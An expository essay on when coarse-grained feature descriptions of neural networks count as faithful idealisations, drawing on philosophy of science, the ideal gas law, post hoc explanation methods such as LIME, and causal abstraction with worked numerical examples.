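# Coarse-grained feature descriptions of neural networks: when are they faithful idealisations?

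## Features, fields and the difference between leaving out and distorting

A neural network is a computer program that consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and an automatic training procedure sets their values. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output for a given input, but almost nobody can explain that output by reading the weights. Researchers therefore describe networks in coarser terms. Some use a few thousand "features", such as the presence of French text or of a dog in a picture. Others use smooth statistical quantities that summarise many parts of the network at once. The search for descriptions of a network's internal workings is called mechanistic interpretability.

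All coarse-grained feature descriptions leave things out, and most are also strictly false in some respect. A false description can still be useful, as the ideal gas law is for ordinary air even though it treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. The dispute is about when a false description of a network is a useful idealisation, like the gas law, and when it is just a mistake about how the network works. This is harder to settle because interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out.

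### What is inside a network

A network consists of units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input.

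A layer of a thousand units produces a thousand activations, which we can treat as a vector, an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a fixed set of proportions across the units, such as strongly up on one and slightly down on another. A readout measures how far an activation vector points along a direction. We calculate it by multiplying the matching entries of the vector and the direction, then adding the products.

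It would be convenient if every unit stood for one recognisable thing. A few do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, and in language models clean units seem to be rare. So researchers moved from units to directions. The stock example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". On this view the activation vector h is a weighted sum,

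h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction that belongs to a feature and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Elhage and colleagues take this to be a substantive hypothesis about networks, and it is one. Nothing in the definition of a network guarantees it.

The sum can have more terms than the layer has units. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference is rare if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained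 small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the counterexample of two features that each lie along one of two axes. Rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and do not interfere.

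Researchers use several tools to find features and test claims about them. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as whether the text is French, from the activations. In an *intervention*, a researcher sets an internal variable to a chosen value and records what follows. Interventions include *ablation*, which removes something, for instance by setting an activation to zero; *patching*, which swaps in activations from a run on a different input; and *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to push the output towards a desired result. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network for finding features that nobody has named in advance. It turns a layer's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the vector by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. Training rewards accurate rebuilding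 and penalises sums with many terms, but the resulting directions depend partly on the researcher's settings.

A list of features can be a coarse description of a layer even if it has more entries than the layer has dimensions, because the description uses only a few entries for any one input and ignores whatever their sum fails to reconstruct.

These tools support claims of different strength. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats probes as clues, and asks researchers to derive predictions from the internal variables they propose and test those predictions by intervention. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract information about the feature from the layer. At a higher level, replacing the activations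 with their reconstruction preserves the network's behaviour. Above that, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the route the researcher claimed. They reserve "mechanistic faithfulness" for the top level, where the feature-based account correctly predicts the results of interventions not used to build it.

### Two senses of "feature"

So far, "feature" has had two meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate them with a distinction that philosophers of mind use routinely. The *vehicle* of a representation is the part of the system that carries the information, here a unit or a direction in activation space. The *content* is what the representation stands for, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who reports having "found the Golden Gate Bridge feature" might mean either,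 and the two claims need different evidence.

The label and the direction can also be wrong independently. A direction may play a real part in the computation but be mislabelled, as when a researcher calls it the cat direction and it responds to anything cat-shaped. Or the label may fit the inputs well even though the network doesn't use the direction as a unit.

Neither sense has a settled definition. For the content sense, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat plus car" qualifies as much as "cat" does, which seems wrong. The second limits features to properties that people can understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding network might have discovered that chemists have not. They loosely settle on the third, properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and admit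 that it is slightly circular. For the vehicle sense, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers apply the word to neurons, directions and the components of circuits (the subnetworks that carry out a particular task), and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Some coarse descriptions use fields instead of features. A field is a quantity with a value at every point of a space, and a field description replaces many separate units with one such continuous quantity. For example, a weather map assigns a temperature to every point in the air, although air consists of separate molecules with gaps between them. For a network, a theorist might replace a thousand individual activations with a smooth curve for how activation values are distributed across the layer, then work out how that curve changes from one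 layer to the next. Population-level analyses, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) places one level above circuits, are similar in that they describe the geometry of activity across many units at once.

### Omission, distortion and inexactness

Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes two ways a description can simplify its subject. An *abstraction* leaves things out but remains literally true, while an *idealisation* treats a thing as having properties it clearly lacks, for the sake of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives an example of each. A model that gives only the positions of the planets over time is an abstraction. A model of motion on an ice rink that sets friction to zero is an idealisation, because real ice has a little friction. *Approximation* is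 a matter of closeness, as when we say that a pendulum has a period of roughly two seconds.

One model can do several of these at once. The simplest models in population genetics track the frequencies of gene variants at a single place on the genome, which is abstraction, and assume an infinite population, which is idealisation. Omission also tends to become distortion when someone writes an equation. A physicist who leaves out friction normally has to set it to zero, which is false. Similarly, describing a layer as a list of features and leaving out the interference between them usually means treating that interference as zero, which is also false.

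Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, makes a further distinction that matters for networks. In his usage, an approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation introduces a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties inexactly describe the first. For a body falling through thin air, "its speed after time t is about gt", where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is an approximation, and a good one early in the fall. "It falls like a body in a vacuum" is an idealisation, because it refers to another body.

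An approximation cannot always be turned into an idealisation. Norton's example is a colony of bacteria whose numbers follow a smooth exponential curve. Bacteria come in whole numbers, so the curve is nearly always slightly wrong. An error of half a bacterium is 5% of a colony of ten and 0.00005% of a colony of a million. The relative error shrinks towards zero as the colony grows, but there is no infinite colony for which the curve is exactly right, because for an infinite colony the law reduces to "infinity equals infinity". In other cases the limiting system exists but has the wrong properties. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinite cylinder it becomes in the limit has a ratio of 2. Theorists who let the width of a network go to infinity likewise have to check that the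 infinite network has the properties that finite networks approach as they widen.

A feature description can be either an approximation or an idealisation in Norton's sense. "This layer's activations are close to a sum of a few directions" is an approximation. Elhage and colleagues also consider the possibility that the networks we observe are noisily simulating larger, sparser ones, in which every feature has its own neuron and features don't interfere. The larger network is an idealisation because it is a second, imaginary system. The claim that the real network computes as the imaginary one would is much stronger than the claim that its activations are close to a sum of a few directions.

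### Three features in two dimensions

In a small example, a layer has two units and three features, whose strengths are never negative. The features' directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. Training produced this arrangement in some of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, and Shi and colleagues work through its arithmetic. The dot product of any two different directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5, so each active feature adds its strength to its own readout and subtracts half of it from the other two. A rectifier then sets negative readouts to zero.

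| True strengths | Readouts | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1.2, 0.4, 0 | 1, −0.2, −0.8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the rectifier removes the errors completely, whatever the feature's strength. When two are equally active, its output contains the correct two, each at half its strength. When a strong feature accompanies a weak one, the weak one can vanish, and the result is indistinguishable from a single feature at strength 1. This is a small example of coarse-graining, in which two different states of the layer map to one state of the description, and the lost difference is signal. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as if none were active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

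"This layer holds three separate features" is therefore a good description only while the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 1% of the inputs where any is active. If each is active on 30% of inputs, that share rises to about a third.

The description is strictly false in every one of these cases, since three directions in a plane are never independent. Whether this leads to an error depends on which inputs the network receives. Someone who searches for odd inputs, or attacks the network with them, will encounter such errors far more often than the training data would suggest.

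Whether "three separate features" is a harmless simplification of the layer also depends on the rest of the network. A different decoder could subtract the smallest of the three readouts from all of them and multiply by two thirds. This recovers the strengths exactly whenever at least one feature is off, so the halving in the second line of the table comes from the rectifier and not from the way the layer stores its features. The halving does no harm if a later layer only checks which features exceed 0.25, but if that layer adds up the rectified strengths, it gets 1 instead of 2.

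### Which errors are harmless, and who decides?

Some critics have argued that after-the-fact explanations of opaque models must be wrong, and that people should stop using such models where the stakes are high. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that strict fidelity to the truth has never been a requirement in science, and that the task is to tell idealisations apart from deceptive explanations. Godfrey-Smith describes two ways to go wrong here. One is to conclude, because a simplified description works, that there is nothing more to the system. The other is to treat a summary, such as a statistic, as a part of the system with causal powers of its own. The second mistake would be easy to make about a direction extracted from a large set of activations.

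There are at least six accounts of which errors are harmless. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a model may distort only details that make no difference to what it explains, a view that *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes and disputes. Researchers who work with causal abstraction decide by experiment, requiring that interventions on the description and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. In physics, one answer is that a coarse description needs a separation of scales, so that fine detail hardly affects the large-scale quantities. In neuroscience, one answer is that the right level of description is the joint activity of whole populations of units. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, and they doubt that a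 single correct division has to exist. Sceptics about features reply that the mechanism has no such parts, so a description in terms of features is mistaken about the network, however useful it may be.

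## The view that only what makes no difference may be distorted

Strevens's rule lets a model misstate only those causes that are "details that do not matter to the explanatory target", a phrase of his quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. A modeller therefore has to name the target, the thing to be explained, first. The same molecules are involved in explaining why a gas's pressure doubles when its volume halves and why the gas turns liquid under enough pressure, but a detail that makes no difference to one explanation can be decisive in the other.

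In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens describes a modeller who starts, at least in imagination, with a completely accurate model of a system and changes one parameter to a false value. This value is usually zero, so that there is no air resistance, for example, or no attraction between molecules. The idealisation is valid if the altered model still explains the target. It makes calculation easier, and Strevens thinks it is also a way to signal that a factor plays no part in the explanation, which philosophers call "flagging". A physicist who sets the size of molecules to zero tells colleagues that collisions between molecules play no part in explaining Boyle's law, the rule that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume.

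The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), sorts idealisations by scientists' aims. In *Galilean* idealisation, they distort a model because the accurate version is too hard to compute, and they expect to restore the missing detail later. In *minimalist* idealisation, which includes Strevens's account, they keep only the factors that make a difference and have no reason to restore the others. In *multiple-model* idealisation, they keep several incompatible models because no single one does everything they want. Chemists, for instance, use two theories of bonding with conflicting assumptions.

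A researcher who describes a layer as a list of features might be idealising in any of these ways. If they ignore interference because they cannot yet work out its effects, the idealisation is Galilean and commits them to very little. If they ignore it because they think it does not affect the output, the idealisation is minimalist and commits them to a factual claim about the network that could be false.

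### The ideal gas at 1 atmosphere and at 100

The ideal gas law is PV = NkT, where P is pressure, V volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. Physicists can derive it by summing e^(−E/kT) over all the states the gas could be in, where E is the energy of each state. The derivation falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, so each molecule can be anywhere in the container regardless of the others. Each therefore contributes a factor of V, and the sum is proportional to V^N. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of the sum grows with volume, so P = NkT/V.

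Without that assumption, the derivation gives the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, C between triplets, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. Its error depends on B, which physicists have measured for many gases, and on the volume per molecule.

LibreTexts' *A9*, a table of second virial coefficients, gives constants a, b and c for the formula B = a − b·e^(c/T). For carbon dioxide at 300 K, roughly room temperature, B is 137.6 − 87.7 × e^(325.7/300), or about −122 cm³ per mole. One mole of an ideal gas at that temperature and 1 atmosphere fills about 24,600 cm³, so the correction to the ideal gas law, B/V, is −122/24,600, or about −0.5%. At 100 atmospheres the ideal volume is a hundred times smaller, so the correction is a hundred times larger.

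| Gas | B (cm³ per mole) | Correction at 1 atm | Correction at 100 atm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, 300 K | −15 | −0.06% | −6% |
| Carbon dioxide, 400 K | −60 | −0.2% | −18% |
| Carbon dioxide, 300 K | −122 | −0.5% | no longer a gas |

The figures at 100 atmospheres are rough, because C and the later terms start to matter. In the last row the formula would give −50%, but that number is meaningless because carbon dioxide is a liquid at 300 K and 100 atmospheres. Its critical point, above which gas and liquid are no longer distinct, is at 304.1 K and about 73 atmospheres. It is liquid because its molecules attract one another, and the ideal gas law leaves out that attraction. The law makes the same assumption in every cell of the table. At 1 atmosphere the assumption is harmless for both gases, unless someone needs accuracy better than half a percent. At 100 atmospheres it is tolerable for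 argon if a 6% error is acceptable, but unusable for carbon dioxide at room temperature.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, use the virial expansion to argue against the idea of flagging. The expansion already shows, without assuming anything false, that interactions stop mattering as V grows. On their view the falsehood is only a convenience that makes the calculation quicker and the point easier to notice. They imagine people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are sentient beings who have banished Einstein. The pretence leads these people to a truth, but it seems wrong to say that it has any scientific value. If the accurate calculation had not shown that the interactions stop mattering, flagging them as irrelevant would have been a mistake.

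This objection concerns what falsehoods are good for and doesn't challenge Strevens's rule about when they are allowed. But it does mean that the accurate calculation, or an adequate substitute for it, is what justifies ignoring molecular attraction. How much is needed in place of the calculation is disputed. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers' standard account of removing idealisations is itself too idealised, and that physics offers a wider range of ways to justify idealisations.

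### Nitrogen from roads and from farms

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, which the RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the institute limited nitrogen from roads to travelling 5 km in the model, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. It later removed the limit because it led the model to attribute too much of the pollution to farms.

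In this model, a nature reserve 8 km from a motorway would have received no nitrogen from it, however much arrived in reality. This might hardly matter for estimating pollution beside the motorway, but it does matter for working out how much pollution came from each source, which people also wanted to know. The limit also applied only to roads and not to farms, so the errors all biased the comparison in the same direction. Applying the same cutoff to farms might have made the model less accurate about them but the comparison fairer.

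### Must explanations of opaque models be wrong?

Computer scientists first had this argument about *post hoc* explanations of AI, before it reached internal features. These explanations use a separate, simpler model to account for a decision that an opaque model has already made. The best-known method, LIME, makes small changes to one input, such as a loan application, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a linear equation to the results. The equation's coefficients indicate which items in the application mattered most. SHAP, a rival method, uses game theory to divide credit for the output among the items. Both are called feature-importance methods, but "feature" here means an item of the input, such as the applicant's income, not anything inside the network.

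In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations must be wrong. She also pointed out that simpler models, which people can read directly, are often about as accurate. Other critics called post hoc explanation "fool's gold" that yields only "ersatz understanding".

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the charge as an argument with three premises: the explaining model computes a different function from the original, it sometimes gives different answers, and a model with both faults probably does not give much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two, because nobody would need the opaque model if a simple one reproduced it perfectly. He rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and people still learn something about gases from it.

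He then looks for signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just an error, and finds three in LIME. It simplifies, it flags unimportant items by setting their influence to exactly zero, and it focuses on one causal pattern among many. He takes this last use of idealisation from Angela Potochnik, who ties idealisation to the interests of its users. His example of focusing is a model of vampire bats, which feed hungry neighbours with regurgitated blood. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they let biologists isolate the long-term benefit of sharing.

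Fleisher's defence works against the claim that post hoc explanations can never give understanding, but it does much less to show that any particular explanation gives it. He says that anyone can write down a simple and obviously false model, and that the three signs count only alongside ordinary evidence such as successful prediction. The third sign, focusing, also departs from Strevens's view because, as Fleisher describes it, focusing removes factors that do make a difference. LIME can rate the size of an applicant's existing loans as unimportant because small changes to it have no effect, even if a large change would reverse the decision. Under Strevens's rule, this is legitimate only if the explanation is meant to cover just the effect of small changes, and an applicant who reads "unimportant" may well not take it that way.

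### Sullivan's five-part test

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows what these methods aim to achieve, but not whether they achieve it. Her test has five parts, and an explanation must pass all of them and keep them consistent with one another.

The first is *purpose*. LIME was designed to help users trust a model, but a patient may trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis, while other people trust only once they know the reasons, so they need different explanations. The second is the *practice*, meaning the kind of idealisation and why it suits the purpose. The third is the *ideals*, the values behind the practice, which for minimalist idealisation are simplicity and isolating the factors that make a difference. The fourth is the *rules*, which turn those ideals into a check that someone can carry out. The fifth is the *user-facing explanation*, which matters because a rejected loan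 applicant probably doesn't know what LIME has distorted, whereas physicists know where the gas law is false.

Most of the difficulty is in the rules. Sullivan considers three, writing b for the opaque model and e for the explaining model:

- *Map*: e and b give the same output for every input.
- *Elimination*: take the items that e marks as irrelevant. Removing any subset of them from the input leaves b's decision unchanged.
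- *Prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Feature-importance methods fail the map rule. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the opaque model almost 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. The probabilistic version of the rule is easier to satisfy, but she suspects that even 80% agreement is too low to support a causal claim. Agreement is also weak evidence here, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Elimination addresses those reasons directly, but in 2024 she knew of no experiment that tested it. The indirect evidence was discouraging, because other researchers had made LIME and SHAP produce explanations that hid the input that mattered most.

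Counterfactual explanations have a different problem. They report a small change that would have reversed the decision, as in "you would have got the loan with £5,000 more income". Their defenders say they cannot be false, since they come from the opaque model itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to select a few counterfactuals out of many, and that the right selection depends on the purpose. If an applicant's race mattered most, advice on how to get the loan next time must leave it out, because the applicant cannot change it, but leaving it out of an explanation of the decision would be deceptive. Advice also has to be right about the world. For example, someone who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, and most methods for generating such advice do not try to model connections like that.

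Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, generalise the point about the world. Even if a model predicts a natural phenomenon perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, it does not follow that the phenomenon works the way the model does, because neither result comes from examining the phenomenon's own structure. They apply this to accounts of a network's internal circuits too. If researchers find a feature in a network that predicts protein shapes, and it passes every test of faithfulness, they have learned something about the network, but biochemists would still need to establish whether proteins depend on the property it represents.

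Sullivan's conclusion that failure is widespread depends on her assumption that the methods attempt minimalist idealisation. She says they might do better as a set of partial models used together. For example, attacks designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But someone would then have to decide what to believe when the methods disagree.

### Applying the test to an internal feature

Sullivan wrote the elimination rule for inputs, but it also applies to activations. Suppose a researcher claims that a layer works through a certain list of features. The layer's activation vector is then the sum of the part those features account for and a remainder. The minimalist claim is that the remainder makes no difference to some behaviour, and the obvious test is to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. In one respect this is easier than in physics. Interpretability researchers can run the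 network itself, so they have the completely accurate starting model that Strevens describes, which scientists normally can only imagine.

Whether the remainder makes a difference depends on which behaviour researchers record. Suppose a language model is choosing between "Paris" and "Lyon" as the next word, and each word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Paris scores 5 and Lyon scores 4, but the remainder supplies 2 points of Lyon's score, so removing it lowers Lyon to 2. Paris is the top word either way, so the remainder makes no difference to which word comes first. But if the model picks words at random according to their probabilities, removing the remainder reduces Lyon's chance of being picked from 27% to 5%.

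The rule also requires that removing any subset of the remainder change nothing, which is stricter than requiring this only when all of it is removed at once. Suppose instead that the remainder has two pieces, one adding 2 to Lyon's score and the other subtracting 2. Removing both leaves the score at 4, so the description passes that weaker test. Removing only the second raises Lyon to 6, ahead of Paris. The pieces cancel each other on this input, but on another input where only one is active, leaving out the remainder could change the answer. Even twenty pieces have about a million subsets, so testing every subset is rarely practical and researchers would have to sample.

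They also have to decide how to remove the remainder. Setting activations to zero can put a layer in a state it never reaches in normal use, and that state, rather than the loss of the remainder, might then cause a change in output. Replacing the remainder with its value on another input avoids part of this problem, but the result then depends on which input they choose.

Interference between features raises a further difficulty, because there may be no parameter to set to zero. Strevens discusses a similar case in genetics. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists in regions with malaria because one copy protects against malaria, even though two copies cause anaemia. Biologists explain this with models that leave out genetic drift, the chance variation in which genes reach the next generation. But no single number in the accurate model stands for drift, since chance is part of how cells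 divide and combine. Some geneticists therefore let the model's population grow without limit, which shrinks the variation towards zero. Likewise, three directions in a two-dimensional layer can't all be at right angles to each other, so to describe three features without interference, a researcher has to imagine a wider layer and then show that the real layer acts like it for the behaviour in question.

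The philosopher Collin Rice doubts that models can be divided cleanly enough into accurate and inaccurate parts for any test of this kind. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way* he argues that these parts usually depend on one another, so that the distortion runs through most of the model. He would justify such models by universality, the fact that physically different systems can share the same large-scale behaviour. His objection partly applies to sparse autoencoders. The assumption that few features are active at once is an idealisation, but it also shapes which directions the autoencoder finds, so a researcher cannot treat the directions as accurate and the sparsity as a separate, harmless falsehood. The removal test can still show that a description has failed, whatever the source of the error, by showing that the listed directions alone do not preserve the behaviour.

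### No difference to what?

The main objection to Strevens's account is that it makes whether a distortion is legitimate depend on the choice of target. Almost any distortion is allowed if the target is loose enough, but almost none is if the target is the network's exact output on every possible input. A researcher could also choose the target after seeing the results, for example by claiming that a feature description that gets the probabilities wrong was only meant to explain the top word. According to the objection, the account therefore never establishes whether a description is faithful and only moves the disagreement to what the description should explain.

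The best reply is that difference-making is relative but not arbitrary. Once someone has chosen a target, whether a detail makes a difference to it is a matter of fact. If the target is the pressure of carbon dioxide at 300 K to within 1%, attraction between molecules makes no relevant difference at 1 atmosphere but a very large one at 100. A claim that a feature description is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it names the behaviour, the range of inputs and the size of error it allows. Researchers should settle all three before they test the description.

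This deals with the worry about moving the target afterwards, but it does not settle which target to choose, and some disputes about features may be disputes about that choice. One researcher may want to know only what the network will output. Another may want to know the steps by which it gets there, and then erasing a real step is a distortion that matters even if no output ever changes. Both can use Strevens's rule to judge whether a given description succeeds, but the rule gives neither a reason to adopt the other's question.

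## The view that interventions must agree at both levels

To learn the steps by which a network reaches its answers, a researcher has to do more than compare outputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose an experimental test. The researcher changes one step in the high-level description, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the two still agree. If they agree after every such change, the description is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

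### Intervening first or translating first

Both levels must be expressed as *causal models*. A causal model consists of a list of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for calculating each variable from the others. A network is already a causal model, since its units are the variables and its weights and rectifiers supply the rules. A high-level description becomes one when someone writes it as an algorithm.

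Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are of the same kind, meaning that both match or both don't. Two squares next to two circles is a "yes", and so is a square and a circle next to a star and a moon. Two squares next to a star and a moon is a "no". The obvious algorithm has three steps. Code each object as 0 or 1, and call the four inputs A₁ to A₄. Then:

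- B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A *hard intervention* replaces the rule that computes a variable with a constant, then recomputes everything downstream. For example, setting B₂ to 0 makes the rest of the algorithm proceed as if the second pair didn't match, whether or not it does.

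Two maps connect the levels. One, τ, translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

where L is the low-level model, H the high-level one, i an intervention on L, and "Run" means calculating the value of every variable. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention, make it on the algorithm and run that. Both routes must give the same result for every intervention that ω translates. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition covers ordinary runs too.

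### A network that compares pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand for this task. It has four inputs, X₁ to X₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, Y. The first hidden layer calculates

max(0, X₁ − X₂), max(0, X₂ − X₁), max(0, X₃ − X₄), max(0, X₄ − X₃).

At most one unit of the first two is above zero, and their sum is the size of the difference between X₁ and X₂. Call this p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair q. The second hidden layer calculates max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, and applies a rectifier:

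Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

Some versions of the paper's text lack the minus signs on the last two weights. The network doesn't work without them, because two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 instead of 0. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts the same two terms.

The translation sets B₁ to 1 if the first two hidden units are equal and to 0 if they differ. It sets B₂ in the same way from the other two units. It sets C to 1 if Y is zero and to 0 if Y is positive.

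On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the answer should be "no". The researcher then replaces the second pair's two hidden values with those from a run on (0, 0, 0, 1), where the second pair doesn't match. This kind of patching is called an *interchange intervention*. The first input is the *base* and the second is the *source*.

| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Y | Algorithm |
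|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 |
| After the swap | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 |

The input is the same in both rows, but the network's answer changes from "no" to "yes", just as the algorithm's does when someone sets B₂ to 0. This match is better evidence about the network's steps than a perfect score on the task, because a network that had memorised all sixteen answers would also get one.

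The match holds for every possible swap. With inputs of 0 and 1, p and q can each only be 0 or 1, so Y is 0 when they are equal and 0.01 when they aren't. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* handles three shapes and has 81 possible inputs. Changing both intermediate steps at once, each to values from its own source input, gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations of inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that verifies the match.

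### Leaving things out without saying anything false

The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of this network. This means each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, a map turns each group's values into values of the high-level variable, and the condition above holds under those maps. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such grouping is a combination of three operations. *Marginalisation* drops variables, here the whole second hidden layer. *Variable merge* combines several variables into one, as when two hidden units become B₁. *Value merge* treats several values as the same, as when the hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B₁ = 0.

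Marginalisation differs from setting a factor to zero. The second hidden layer affects the answer, and the algorithm includes that effect in its rule for getting C from B₁ and B₂. An exact constructive abstraction therefore omits detail but is literally true of the inputs and interventions that the maps cover, which makes it an abstraction in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

Value merge works only if the merged values have the same effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trained bird pecks at anything red. A model of this bird can treat crimson and scarlet as one value, "red". If the bird pecked only at crimson, "make the target red" would have different results depending on the shade, and no higher-level rule could predict both. Strevens would reach the same conclusion, because the shade makes no difference to whether the original bird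 pecks but does make a difference for a bird that pecks only at crimson.

### Inputs other than 0 and 1

The network's units can take any real value, and the match fails if the inputs can too. When neither pair matches, the answer should be "yes", so Y should be zero. But if p is the larger difference, Y is positive when p − q is greater than 0.99(p + q), which means p is more than 199 times q. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), p is 200 and q is 1, so Y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the network wrongly answers "no".

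A weight of −0.999 would raise the limit from 199 to 1,999. A weight of −1 would remove it, but Y would then always be zero and the network would answer "yes" to everything. No single value for these weights works for all real inputs.

The paper's maps exclude such inputs. The algorithm's inputs can only be 0 or 1, and the map leaves inputs unchanged, so an input of 200 has no translation and the condition doesn't apply to it. Hidden values need a similar limit. The map for B₁ depends only on whether two units are equal, so setting both to 5 would count as a matching pair, although the next layer would calculate a difference of 10. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues exclude such states by leaving the map undefined for any hidden values that no permitted input produces, and Geiger, Harding and Icard mention the same restriction in a footnote.

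The algorithm is therefore exactly right about the network for sixteen inputs but wrong for some others. A researcher who cared about all real inputs could keep the algorithm as an idealisation and state its range of validity, or write an exact algorithm that records the sizes of the differences and makes an exception above 199. The exact algorithm would be longer and probably less useful for most purposes.

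Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar choice, imagining a network that follows the pairs algorithm except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. Strictly speaking, the network implements an algorithm that includes this exception, not the pairs algorithm itself. But they think the pairs algorithm might explain more, partly because we can then say that the network *misrepresents* the odd pair. If the exception is part of the algorithm, there is no error to explain. So even on this view, there can be reasons to prefer a description that is strictly false.

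### Scoring an imperfect match

A trained network and its coarse-grained description usually won't match exactly. Grading how closely they match requires three choices: how to measure the distance between the two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give the example of describing ordinary addition by a model that works only with multiples of ten. If we round each number down, 17 + 18 becomes 10 + 10 = 20, but the true sum, 35, rounds down to 30. The error is ten when the last digits add up to ten or more, and zero otherwise. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error over all pairs is 4.5. Some theorists use the largest error instead, which is ten.

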